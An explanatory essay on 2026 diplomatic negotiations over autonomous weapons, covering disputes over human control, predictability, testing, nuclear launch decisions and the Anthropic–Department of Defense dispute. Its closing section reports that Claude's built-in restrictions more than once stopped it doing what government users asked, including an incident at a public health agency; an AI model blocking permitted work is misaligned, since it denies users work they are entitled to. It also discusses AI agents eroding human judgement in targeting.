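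On 1 September 2026 the chair reversed the word order because, he said, several delegations found it ambiguous to put "human" directly before "control", according to a United Nations transcript. The United States welcomed the change, saying that the group had never agreed on the term "human control" and that weapons had contained automated controls for decades. Israel said that afternoon that the old order could make people think of continuous supervision, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

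Norway, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and China preferred the old order, "human judgement and control". Pakistan feared that "control" on its own would suggest that a machine could control itself. Sri Lanka wanted judgement to come first because a court can convict a commander of a war crime only on the basis of what he intended and knew. Belgium pointed out that the old wording was already a compromise for states that had wanted "meaningful human control".

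To balance the change, the chair proposed a second sentence allowing people to exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the attack's anticipated effects that it would comply with IHL. Israel wanted to remove the requirement to make this determination, so that only the legality of the result would matter. Pakistan worried that the sentence required too little, because a commander who decided in good faith before the launch that the attack would be lawful would have done his duty even if he could not restrain the weapon afterwards.

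Ireland proposed that people must keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that air defences may have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile, too little time for a person to intervene usefully. Finland noted that every weapon has a point after which nobody can stop it, and said that an autonomous weapon's own software might still abort the attack. Norway thought these objections misread the proposal. In its view, whenever the law requires a person to make a judgement, that person must be able to apply it to the weapon at that time.

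The officer's missing data link matters a great deal on Norway's account, because the law may require him to reassess if civilians enter the valley, but it matters little on Israel's as long as the strike turns out to be lawful.

### What Türkiye and Russia reserved

Before the group adopted its report, Türkiye said it interpreted the references to control and human judgement as creating no new legal standard and not requiring constant direct human control at every phase, according to a United Nations transcript of 4 September. This interpretation does not bind anyone else, but Norway, the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots had also said that constant control was not required, so that point was hardly in dispute. The main disagreement was over whether a person must be able to intervene at all after the launch.

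Russia's reservation is broader. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, at a meeting the following week to prepare the review conference, Russia called human control an important means of complying with the law but said that states should decide its specific forms and methods. In May 2025 it had listed some acceptable forms, including limits on target types, duration and area, and the ability to deactivate a weapon. But if each state chooses its own forms, other states cannot call the absence of a particular form a breach.

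### Whether the law already requires human control

Türkiye argued that human control is not yet a rule of customary law, which requires consistent practice by states and a belief that the law requires that practice. The United States agreed. Australia and Denmark also regard control as a way of complying with IHL rather than a separate duty. Austria had argued in May 2025 that developing the law is part of states' job, and gave the Convention on Cluster Munitions as an example.

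The ICRC takes a middle position. It says that existing law already obliges an attacker to direct and limit a weapon's effects, but that this obligation does not always require control over the weapon itself. For example, a soldier cannot steer a bullet after firing it, but he knows roughly where it will go.

The difference would matter if software became better than soldiers at telling tanks from buses. Russia already argues that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. If human control is only a means of complying with the law, an army with such software could argue that it needed less of it. If control is a separate duty, the officer's launch could be unlawful even if the munition hit only a tank.

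### For and against a vague standard

Rebecca Crootof, the legal scholar who listed factors in the success of weapons bans, discussed the case for vagueness in 2016. A loose phrase can win the support of governments that would reject any precise version, and it can apply to weapons as different as mines and missiles. A rule that an operator must watch a video feed makes sense for a drone over a city but not for a mine. Brazil made a similar argument in Geneva, calling "context-appropriate" an elegant way to recognise that the need for control varies with the weapon, the place and the mission.

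Ukraine was more cautious. It said that states could leave control and judgement partly undefined as a strategy, as long as they did so knowingly. But it wanted criteria in the text, because some governments might exploit the lack of a definition. It cited the "reasonable military commander", a standard that the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia developed for judging attacks. This example gives only limited support for vagueness, because the standard depended on a court that could apply it to particular attacks.

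The main argument against a vague rule is that any government can claim to comply with it. South Korea wanted a footnote or a one-page explanation if the "context-appropriate" formula stayed. Sri Lanka warned that armies would cite the operational context to lower the standard in the middle of a fight. Human Rights Watch thought the formula had the order backwards, and that states should first ask how much control people have and then decide whether a place is suitable for the weapon.

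Some critics of the vague phrase did not want a precise duty either. The United States and South Korea said they preferred to discuss specific measures. Israel, which had also opposed the phrase, said it shared their understanding that the listed measures were practical tools for particular circumstances, not requirements for every situation. The United States did name three measures that it considered always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. By its own account, all three follow from the existing rules on attacks. It also wanted stronger wording in the chair's draft, which required only that people "can" limit a weapon's effects. The United States said they must actually limit them as far as the law requires.

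### A human in the loop as a bright line

The simplest alternative is to require a person to approve every engagement. A European Parliament report moved in this direction by calling for an international ban on "human-out-of-the-loop" weapons, according to Janes. A human-in-the-loop requirement is easy to state and looks all-or-nothing, because someone either approved the shot or did not.

A human control requirement does worse on the other tests of a clear category. It would outlaw the automatic mode of ships' defensive guns. Banning only weapons that nobody can stop would allow those guns, but governments would have to distinguish the banned weapons from ordinary missiles that crews cannot recall after launch. Breaches would also be hard to see, because a Kargu-2 drone looks the same whether a pilot or its software chose the target.

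Approval is also a matter of degree. Bangladesh worried that human involvement could become merely procedural, and Nigeria that it could become nominal. Belgium pointed out that the draft let a weapon change its mission if a human authorised the change, but did not say which human, so a weapon could send its request to an employee of the manufacturer. Belgium wanted the authorisation to come from someone operating the system.

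### Approval in name only

People who work with automated systems tend to accept a machine's suggestions without checking them properly. This habit, known as *automation bias*, can turn human approval into a formality. In its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS asked states to prevent and reduce automation bias "as much as possible", but did not explain how to measure it.

Some invented numbers show how much the quality of a review can vary within the same rule. Suppose software proposes 100 targets, of which 10 are mistakes:

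- A careful reviewer spends ten minutes on each target and catches eight of the ten mistakes. The work takes almost 17 hours, and the army attacks 92 targets, two of them wrongly.
- A hurried reviewer spends 30 seconds on each target and catches one mistake. The work takes 50 minutes, and the army attacks 99 targets, nine of them wrongly.

Both armies can truthfully say that a person approved every strike. The hurried army attacks more than four times as many wrong targets but finishes 20 times faster, so a commander under pressure has a strong reason to prefer its approach.

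Press accounts of the war in Gaza have described Israeli personnel approving targets after very short reviews. Israel has denied the allegation. Outsiders cannot easily settle such a dispute by examining the damage, because the accused army holds the evidence of how long reviewers took and what they looked at.

Supervision can also be nominal. Human Rights Watch told the May 2025 consultation that the value of a "kill switch" depends on how long the operator has to use it. The Interagency Institute, another participant, said that control is meaningful only while a battle moves slowly enough for people to keep up.

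Software may also shape a decision before it reaches the person who approves it. Armies are beginning to use agents built on large language models to combine data, analyse intelligence and manage battles. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) argues that these agents pose a unique and possibly unmanageable risk to human judgement in the steps from finding a target to attacking it. An officer who approves a strike may be relying on a machine's account of what is happening. A rule about who approves the strike would not address this, because the officer would still be the one approving it.

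### Turning the standard into specific measures

Article 36 now describes "meaningful human control" as shorthand that needs more specific obligations to give it substance. Most of the Geneva group's work on control has gone into such obligations. The table lists the main measures in the 2025 and 2026 drafts and what an enemy could realistically learn about each.

| Measure | Main dispute | What an enemy could check |
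|---|---|---|
| Limit the types of target | Whether to allow only objects that are military by nature | What the weapon hit, but not whether a wrong hit was an error |
| Limit the duration | No agreed figure | Time from launch to strike, if the enemy detected the launch |
| Limit the area | No agreed figure | Where it struck, but the enemy would need to know the boundary |
| Limit the number of engagements | Whether to mention it at all | How many warheads a captured weapon carries |
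| Let only people change the mission | Who may authorise a change, and when | Almost nothing without the software and its records |
| Allow deactivation | Whether it must always be possible | Whether recovered weapons contain a self-destruct device |

The limit on target types would probably give an enemy the clearest evidence of a breach. An earlier draft restricted these weapons to *military objectives by nature*, such as tanks, warships and military radars, but the chair removed this limit. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked him to restore it. A tank remains a military object, whereas a bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers and return to civilian use before the weapon arrives. An enemy that found an autonomous weapon's wreckage in a bus would have reason to suspect a breach, though the software might have mistaken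 the bus for an armoured vehicle.

The dispute over the number of engagements was more evenly matched. The chair deleted the phrase from his proposal on 1 September, saying that a limit on the scale of the operation already covered it. Türkiye and Denmark supported the deletion, and Türkiye argued that nobody could usefully fix a number in advance for an operation with many weapons acting together. Stop Killer Robots replied that a weapon permitted to make unlimited attacks seemed neither lawful nor acceptable. Norway suggested that an operator might have to reauthorise the weapon after a set number of attacks. Such a limit would mainly affect reusable drones and guns, because a drone that destroys itself in its first attack cannot exceed it.

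Outsiders can barely observe whether a weapon keeps to limits on changing its mission. Türkiye feared that such limits would stop a weapon from defending itself or finishing its task when jamming cut it off from its operators. It later recorded its understanding that a weapon may still navigate and protect itself within limits that a person authorised beforehand. The chair also found "substantially" too ambiguous, according to a United Nations transcript of 3 September, and replaced it with "material" to describe the changes that matter, though an enemy would find both words equally hard to apply.

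The United States wanted to require deactivation only where feasible and only once a weapon no longer served its military purpose, as the CCW's protocol on mines does. China proposed that designers build in suitable deactivation or self-destruct functions "as needed". Unlike a recall order, a self-destruct timer works even when the enemy is jamming the data link. But its time is set before launch, so it cannot respond if civilians arrive before then.

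States also disagreed over whether the measures were compulsory. The ICRC said all of them were necessary, although their details would vary. Australia would not accept wording that required them in every case, and Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations. Norway praised the chair for an introductory sentence that made the list neither mandatory nor optional. Bangladesh objected to wording such as "include inter alia" and "can limit" because it could make the safeguards optional.

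Even compulsory measures would constrain armies little without numerical limits, and the ICRC itself pointed out that the draft set no maximum area or time. A munition that can fly at 100 kilometres an hour in any direction could be about 17 kilometres away after 10 minutes, somewhere within 870 square kilometres. After two hours it could be 200 kilometres away, within an area 144 times as large. Both flights have a limited duration, so a government that set its own limit at two hours could truthfully say it had applied the measure. An enemy that considered 10 minutes the proper limit would have no agreed figure to cite.

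## Predictability as a reason to prohibit

Limits on area and duration help a commander foresee what a weapon will do. In 2021 the ICRC went further and recommended that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

Governments have given up weapons because of their unpredictability before. When President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, he said that they had "unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". But he renounced the whole category, so nobody had to judge how unpredictable a particular germ was. A ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons would make unpredictability the test for what is banned, so someone would have to judge each weapon.

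### What has to be predictable

People who call a weapon predictable may be answering any of three questions:

- *Does the machine do what its designers expect?* Engineers can measure this on a test range.
- *Can the commander foresee its effects in this place and at this time?* That depends on the weapon, but also on who and what else is in the area.
- *Can anyone explain its behaviour afterwards?* That takes records, and software whose workings people can interpret.

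A weapon can be predictable in how it works but not in whom it harms, or the other way round. A land mine does what its designers expect, and nobody needs an expert to explain why it exploded, but the soldier who lays it cannot know who will step on it in ten years. A commander who fires an unreliable missile at a lone warship in an empty sea does not know whether it will hit, but he knows that there is nothing else for it to hit.

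Diplomats in Geneva divided the subject further, into four terms. On 2 September 2026 Pakistan explained why it thought the text needed all four, and the next day a delegate from Nottingham University proposed definitions of them, according to United Nations transcripts.

| Word | Nottingham University's definition, in brief | Pakistan's reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | People can dependably anticipate the weapon's behaviour in foreseeable conditions | Commanders must judge from the anticipated effects whether an attack would be lawful |
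| Reliability | The probability that the weapon functions correctly | That judgement means little if the weapon behaves inconsistently |
| Traceability | Someone records and can reconstruct its inputs, outputs and behaviour | Without it, nobody can investigate an attack or hold a person accountable |
| Explainability | People can understand its inputs, outputs and behaviour | The same |

An unreliable weapon can still be predictable. If its software always mistakes one model of combine harvester for a tank, a commander who knows about the fault can keep the weapon away from farmland. Engineers use "traceability" to mean the ability to reconstruct the data and logic behind a system's output. Britain added that the word does not mean tracing an attack to a responsible person, though a lawyer might assume so.

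### Why machine learning makes prediction harder

Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe older weapons such as the Harpy as predictable because their tracking functions are simple. With machine learning, by contrast, engineers show a program many labelled images instead of writing a rule for what a tank looks like. The program adjusts its internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers match the labels.

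A program trained in this way may do well on images like those it learned from and badly on others. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call this brittleness, and say that performance can drop rapidly even when a person would consider the difference irrelevant. Their example is a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Wider training data does not fully solve the problem. If engineers train a model on many landscapes, including tropical ones, but test and adjust it only in temperate Europe, they may fit it so closely to Europe that it gets worse in the tropics.

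An enemy can also create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. Paul Scharre has recounted an American trial in which engineers spent six days teaching a robot to detect approaching marines. On the seventh day, eight marines tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, and two hid under a cardboard box. Even a fault that appears in only one situation out of 1,000 can be unacceptable, because an enemy who discovers that situation can reproduce it every time.

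Weapons can also become less predictable after an army deploys them. The software's accuracy may slowly decline as camouflage, vehicles and seasons change. If the software keeps learning in use, the weapon may also stop behaving as it did when engineers tested it.

Opacity makes all of these failures harder to find and explain. An investigator with complete records might see the image a drone recorded and the software's label, "tank, 94 per cent", and still not learn why the software assigned that label.

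Human soldiers also misidentify targets, and they cannot always explain why. Türkiye similarly said in Geneva that nobody can guarantee the behaviour of any complex system, whether or not people operate it. But soldiers' mistakes tend to differ, while every copy of a program has the same flaw, so 200 drones running the same software may all mistake the same decoy for a target.

### How many tests would be enough

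Suppose an army wants to show that a munition attacks the wrong object less than once in 1,000 engagements, and it runs *n* independent trials without a failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually find the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent, which is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

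After 100 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 per cent, so the munition might still attack the wrong object about once in 33 engagements. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the army needs about 4,700 in total for the same assurance. At an assumed price of $50,000 a round, 3,000 live trials would cost $150 million.

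The calculation also depends on conditions that real testing often fails to meet:

- *The trials must resemble the conditions of use.* If 2,700 trials take place in forest and 300 in desert, all without failure, the bound for the desert is 1 in 100, not 1 in 1,000.
- *The trials must be independent.* If engineers replay 30 recorded scenes 100 times each and the software always gives the same answer to the same scene, they have run only 30 trials, and the bound is almost 10 per cent.
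- *The weapon must stay the same.* An update to the targeting software strictly restarts the count. If engineers fix each failure and then repeat the trials that exposed it, a clean result shows mainly that the fixes worked on those trials.

The bound also does not measure how bad a failure would be. A faulty artillery shell usually fails to explode or lands somewhere near its target. A munition that searches a wide area may fail by attacking a bus many kilometres from the nearest tank.

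Simulation can provide thousands of trials cheaply, but a simulated battlefield contains only what its designers thought to include. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the Geneva group in March, argued that simulations can only indicate how simpler weapons will behave and cannot reliably test more complex ones.

The delegates argued about which adjectives to use for testing. The chair's August proposal dropped "realistic" from its description of simulations because he thought the word ambiguous. Australia, Mexico and others wanted it back. Utrecht University, which sends observers to the talks, proposed testing in "representative and anticipated" environments, according to a United Nations transcript of the afternoon session on 2 September. "Representative" comes closest to what the statistics require. But no set of trials is fully representative of fighting a capable enemy,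 because the enemy chooses some of the conditions after testing ends.

An army can sometimes compensate for weak evidence about how a weapon behaves by choosing where to use it. If a commander knows that an area contains no civilians, he can foresee that a munition launched there will not harm any, even if the only evidence of its reliability is 100 trials without a failure.

### The ban on effects that people cannot anticipate

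The Geneva drafts have included predictability both as a ban and as a duty. The ban, in the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025, covered using an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. It would outlaw particular uses of a weapon rather than a type of weapon, so the same munition might be lawful over a desert and unlawful over a town.

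Part of the ban repeats the existing rule on indiscriminate attacks, which covers weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. The ban adds the word "anticipated", and governments disagreed about whether existing law already implied it.

The United States opposed the ban in September 2026, calling the paragraph unclear and a duplicate of another one, according to a United Nations transcript. It said it could work with the ideas of anticipating and limiting effects but would not support a new prohibition on conduct that existing ones covered. Utrecht University agreed that no international humanitarian law treaty names predictability as a separate requirement, but argued that the rules on precautions and proportionality depend on it, since nobody can weigh civilian harm they cannot foresee. Austria had made a related argument the year before, citing rules that link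 control over an attack to predictability, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, an account of the talks by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

The United States also objected to any general duty to understand a weapon, saying that IHL contains no such norm. The objection is partly persuasive, because people can foresee effects without understanding their cause. Doctors used general anaesthetics for well over a century without knowing exactly how they worked, relying on experience of what the drugs did to patients. An army might similarly rely on trials of a weapon whose software nobody can interpret. But unlike an anaesthetic, a weapon faces an enemy looking for ways to make it fail, and understanding why the software works helps engineers guess what might fool it.

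### Four words that disappeared in September

An earlier draft contained text on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, but the December version left it out, and in March 2026 Stop Killer Robots asked the group to restore it. The draft report of July 2026 restored the four terms and required all of them in the operation and functioning of these weapons. In its working paper for the August session, the ICRC argued that this duty and the ban together put into practice the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

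The July text required weapons to be "adequately" predictable and reliable. In August the chair proposed deleting "adequately", which the chair considered ambiguous, and extending the requirement to cover a weapon's effects as well as its operation. Türkiye objected that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn, and that the text might be read literally as requiring a guarantee. Australia, France, Japan and Singapore also wanted "adequately" or "sufficiently", and Britain preferred "sufficiently".

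Russia's more basic objection was that it did not understand exactly what the terms meant or how anyone would apply them, and could not easily accept them without definitions. The United Arab Emirates wanted weapons to be predictable and reliable but noted that the group had no agreed technical or legal definitions. Mexico, Spain, Peru and Panama supported the terms. The chair asked delegates to look for compromises instead of arguing over whether to delete the paragraph.

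Utrecht University thought the draft already contained most of the substance of predictability, reliability and traceability without using those labels, because its ban on effects that nobody can anticipate requires predictability and its paragraphs on testing and bias deal with reliability. The draft covered traceability least, so the university suggested adding that states should keep records, such as operational logs, detailed enough for them to review how a weapon had functioned.

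On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft that kept three of the words and dropped explainability. He said he had also tried to clarify what the remaining concepts required, according to a United Nations transcript of that morning. Chile and Stop Killer Robots regretted the loss of explainability. Nottingham University said the draft left it unclear what "adequately reliable" required, and offered its own definitions to fix this.

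According to Human Rights Watch, the report that the group adopted about a day and a half later contains none of the four words. Human Rights Watch says that Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text, but does not say who insisted on deleting these words. The ban itself apparently survived, judging by a United Nations transcript of the last evening, in which Türkiye listed the paragraph that had contained it among those it understood to reflect existing obligations.

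If the ban survived, the report still forbids some unpredictable uses, but it no longer specifies which properties a weapon must have for its effects to be foreseeable. The change matters most after an attack, because a commander who must anticipate a weapon's effects has some reason to want a predictable weapon but much less reason to want records that could help convict him.

### Can a matter of degree supply a line?

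The dispute over "adequately" shows why predictability makes a poor bright line. A rule that weapons must be predictable could outlaw every guided weapon, because none is perfectly predictable. If the rule says "adequately predictable", each government decides how much predictability is enough.

A numerical limit would make the rule clearer but hardly easier to check. Suppose two enemies agreed that no autonomous weapon may hit a wrong target more than once in 1,000 attacks. If one recorded 100 attacks by the other and found one wrong hit, this would be weak evidence of a violation, since a weapon at the limit would make at least one wrong hit in about 10 per cent of such samples. Two wrong hits would be strong evidence, because a weapon at the limit would make that many in only about one in 200 samples. But the observer would need to know of all 100 attacks, and to be sure that faulty intelligence,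 a deliberate crime or its own decoys had not caused the errors.

Lawmakers can avoid measuring a property that comes in degrees, such as unpredictability, by regulating a clearer feature that usually accompanies it. Unanchored sea mines could float anywhere, so delegates at The Hague in 1907 required them to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them, rather than banning "unpredictable" mines. The drafters of the cluster munition treaty similarly limited the number and weight of bomblets instead of relying on the failure rates that manufacturers promised.

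For autonomous weapons, a ban on learning in the field could serve the same purpose. Engineers would train the software beforehand and freeze it, so that it would not change after launch. This rule is easy to state and looks all-or-nothing. It also preserves the value of testing, because the army would use the same weapon that was tested. Armies have their own reasons to accept such a limit. Ukraine said in Geneva that any responsible user must want a reliable and predictable weapon, and commanders have good reason to fear one that might learn to attack their own troops.

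A weaker version in the December draft said that states should ensure that a weapon could not "significantly" change its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Mission parameters are settings such as the search area and the types of target. The measure would not clearly have stopped a weapon from changing what it classifies as a tank.

A complete ban on field learning would cover too little. The model that fails in the desert after training in a forest has not learned anything new in the field. Few weapons in service are known to learn by themselves, so the ban would restrict armies little at present. Simmons-Edler and colleagues criticise definitions that depend on a system developing abilities beyond human expectations, because such definitions exclude most of the weapons already in use or close to it. An army could also collect images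 all day, retrain the software overnight and load a new version before the next flight. This would change the weapon as much as learning in the air would, without breaking the rule.

The ban would also cover too much. Many image trackers update their picture of a marked target from frame to frame, because a truck looks different as the drone gets closer. In a loose sense this is learning in flight, and it makes the drone more likely to hit the truck that its pilot chose. Drafters would have to exempt this kind of updating, perhaps by allowing software to refine its picture of one chosen object but not its model of a whole class of targets. An enemy who recovered a wrecked drone would find it hard to check which kind of updating its software did.

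Governments could instead forbid machine learning in target selection altogether. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a similar test, based on whether a weapon needs machine learning to function and whether that learning contributes to decisions about force. They use it to identify weapons that need closer oversight, not to ban them. A ban based on this test would cover both the forest-trained model and the one that learns in flight. But it would still allow the Harpy, even though the people who launch it do not know which radar it will strike or who will be near that radar.

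## Candidate bright lines for military AI

Some proposals would ban weapons for a technical property, such as being unpredictable or learning in the field. Others base the restriction on a particular decision, a kind of victim, the absence of a person, or the amount of computing behind a model. The five tests of a clear category apply to each proposed line: whether it is simple to state, all-or-nothing, visible when broken, separate from weapons that states mean to keep, and resistant to redefinition.

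### No AI in the decision to launch nuclear weapons

When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called it the first such statement by the two countries. Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point. The commitment is one sentence in a meeting summary and includes no way to check compliance.

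That sentence is clearer because it does not mention AI. Using a simple relay to fire missiles when sensors registered a blast would break the commitment as plainly as using a neural network would, so nobody has to define AI.

The word "decision" is harder to define. Before a leader decides whether to launch, sensors have to detect something, someone has to judge whether it is an attack, and planners have to offer a choice of responses. Software could do all of this and leave the leader only to approve a response. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. If software had made that judgement and passed on only its conclusion, a rule requiring a person to decide whether to launch would still have been met.

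A hypothetical example shows how misleading such a conclusion could be. Suppose warning software examines 1,000 suspicious but harmless events a year and wrongly labels one in 10,000 of them an attack. It would raise a false alarm about once every ten years. If real attacks come once in 1,000 years, about 100 of every 101 alarms are false, even though the software classifies harmless events correctly 99.99 per cent of the time. A leader with ten minutes to decide might not know that an alarm is so likely to be false.

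In a 2022 paper for the review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France used a wider formula, promising human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. This would include early warning, though each government decides which actions are critical.

In late 2025 the General Assembly went further and demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The United States, Britain and France had already accepted human control in principle, so they probably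 objected to the resolution's scope or another part of it.

India, which did not vote against the resolution, told a UN disarmament debate in October 2026 that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It said that AI in the wider command system "raises real questions", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). The nuclear powers have therefore come closest to agreeing on the narrow version, which does not cover early warning or advice.

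No outsider could detect a breach of either version, because governments keep their launch procedures secret and a missile launched by software would look the same in flight as one launched on a president's order.

However, the limit may hold without an observer. In the repeated game, an army needs to fear detection only if it would gain by cheating. Most leaders gain nothing by letting a machine start a nuclear war without them, so restraint is worthwhile for them even if nobody would ever notice a breach.

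The exception is a government that fears an enemy will kill its leaders before they can order retaliation. In 1985 the Soviet Union put into service Perimeter, a system that could relay launch orders to its missiles after a strike had cut off the leadership. By most accounts its designers considered a fully automatic version but left the final launch decision to a few officers in a bunker. Automatic retaliation deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, so a government that built it for deterrence would have a reason to announce the breach. But the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, and the Western press did not describe it until 1993.

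### No autonomous weapons that target people

In August 2026 the ICRC asked the Geneva group to ban the development and use of autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ban would also cover any weapon with a target profile that "otherwise represents one or more persons". It would apply in all circumstances, so a commander could not justify using such a weapon by arguing that an area was empty of civilians.

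The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not create a serious risk of breaking the law. A soldier may be lawful to attack at one moment and protected the next, because he has been wounded or is trying to surrender, and the weapon would have to detect this. The ICRC also warns that, if armies develop such weapons, police forces might use them too, which would probably conflict with the rule in human rights law that force must be a last resort. It also sees a risk that armed groups, criminals or terrorists could obtain them.

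The wording follows the Mine Ban Treaty, which defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to be set off by a person. The ICRC's version improves on the treaty by covering weapons "designed or used" in this way, so an army could not defend itself by saying that it had designed a munition for trucks and only later used it against infantry. But it is narrower in that it does not mention stockpiling or transfer, which the treaty also bans.

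The analogy with mines is weakest on visibility. An investigator can establish what sets off a mine by examining its fuse. A target profile is data, and finding a profile of a person in a captured drone would prove little, because a weapon also has to recognise people to avoid them. Investigators would have to find the instruction that makes the drone attack when it detects a person.

A soldier who saw a drone chase his comrade could not tell whether a pilot was flying it, but he would know that it had attacked a person rather than a radar. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would therefore at least narrow the suspicious cases to attacks on people.

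Crewed vehicles are the hard case because a munition that attacks tanks will usually kill the people inside, even though its target profile represents a tank. The ICRC evidently means to allow such attacks, since it lists tanks and warships among the objects that autonomous weapons could lawfully attack, though it does not discuss their crews. Lighter vehicles are more doubtful. Russian soldiers in Ukraine have attacked on motorcycles, for example, and almost anything that matches the profile of a moving motorcycle will have a person riding it.

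An army could go further and claim to be targeting the weapon in a soldier's hands. John Canning, an engineer at an American naval research centre, proposed something close to this in 2006, arguing that machines should target other machines and leave people to target people. Under his proposal, an armed robot would aim at an enemy's weapon, and harm to the person holding it would be treated as incidental. The phrase "otherwise represents" seems meant to cover such robots, but a government could answer that a profile of a rifle represents a rifle. Limiting autonomous weapons to large targets such as tanks, ships and fixed radars would close most of this gap.

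The ban would not cover ships' defensive guns or anti-radar weapons, which makes it easier to accept than a ban on all autonomous weapons. It would still constrain armies significantly. Much of the drone war in Ukraine consists of attacks on individual soldiers, and five countries near Russia have just left the Mine Ban Treaty because they want weapons that go off when a person approaches.

### No fully autonomous weapons

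Campaigners have asked for this line since 2012. In 2026 it became the subject of lawsuits between the US Department of Defense (which now also calls itself the Department of War) and Anthropic, the American company that makes the language model Claude.

Defence agencies had used Claude under a policy whose restrictions included bans on mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two bans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

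Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's side on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take people out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets. He called the partly autonomous weapons in Ukraine vital and said that fully autonomous ones might also become critical to national defence. He objected that current AI systems were not reliable enough to run them and that proper safeguards did not yet exist. He said he had offered to work with the Department on reliability and that it had not accepted.

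The Department objected to a supplier setting the limit. Two days before Amodei's statement, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that their concerns were understandable, but that other vendors would never hold a veto over the Department. His spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the Department did not want to use AI to develop weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic had sought an approval role in operations and had questioned the use of its technology during one. The Justice Department argued that the restrictions could leave commanders unsure what Claude would do and might disable systems in the middle of an operation, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic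 blacklisting* (2026).

Both points were disputed. Michael later explained that the "approval role" referred to a meeting at which, by his account, Anthropic said the Department would have to call the company for an exception to one of the limits. The questioning was a remark by an Anthropic executive to a software vendor, and Amodei had told the Department he had no objection to the operation.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. The California court ruled on 27 August that this was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, though it said the Department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel exclusion under a different statute. Anthropic asked for reconsideration (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ.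 To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*), and on 18 November the government was urging the full court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Neither court based its ruling on whether the limit on weapons was wise.

Neither side claimed to want weapons without people, but their phrases cover different weapons. The Harpy falls within Amodei's definition because it selects a radar and dives on it with nobody in the loop, but it arguably falls outside Parnell's phrase because a person launches it. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) confirms that American policy accepts human judgment exercised before launch. The Department could therefore disclaim any interest in weapons "without human involvement" and still field a Harpy. Anthropic said that the Department's revised contract wording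 had made "virtually no progress" on preventing such uses, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026).

The dispute also shows that a breach is hard to detect, even for the party that wrote the limit. The California court found that the restriction existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce it technically, read the Department's prompts or alter a model after delivering it. The Department is not publicly known to have put Claude into an autonomous weapon, but Anthropic would have no direct way to find out. Congress is somewhat better informed, because the Department must report to it every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

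A company could enforce such a line by training the model to refuse requests that cross it. This worried the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. Its decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) stressed that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The other court had looked at one such incident, at a public health agency, and noted that it involved the commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

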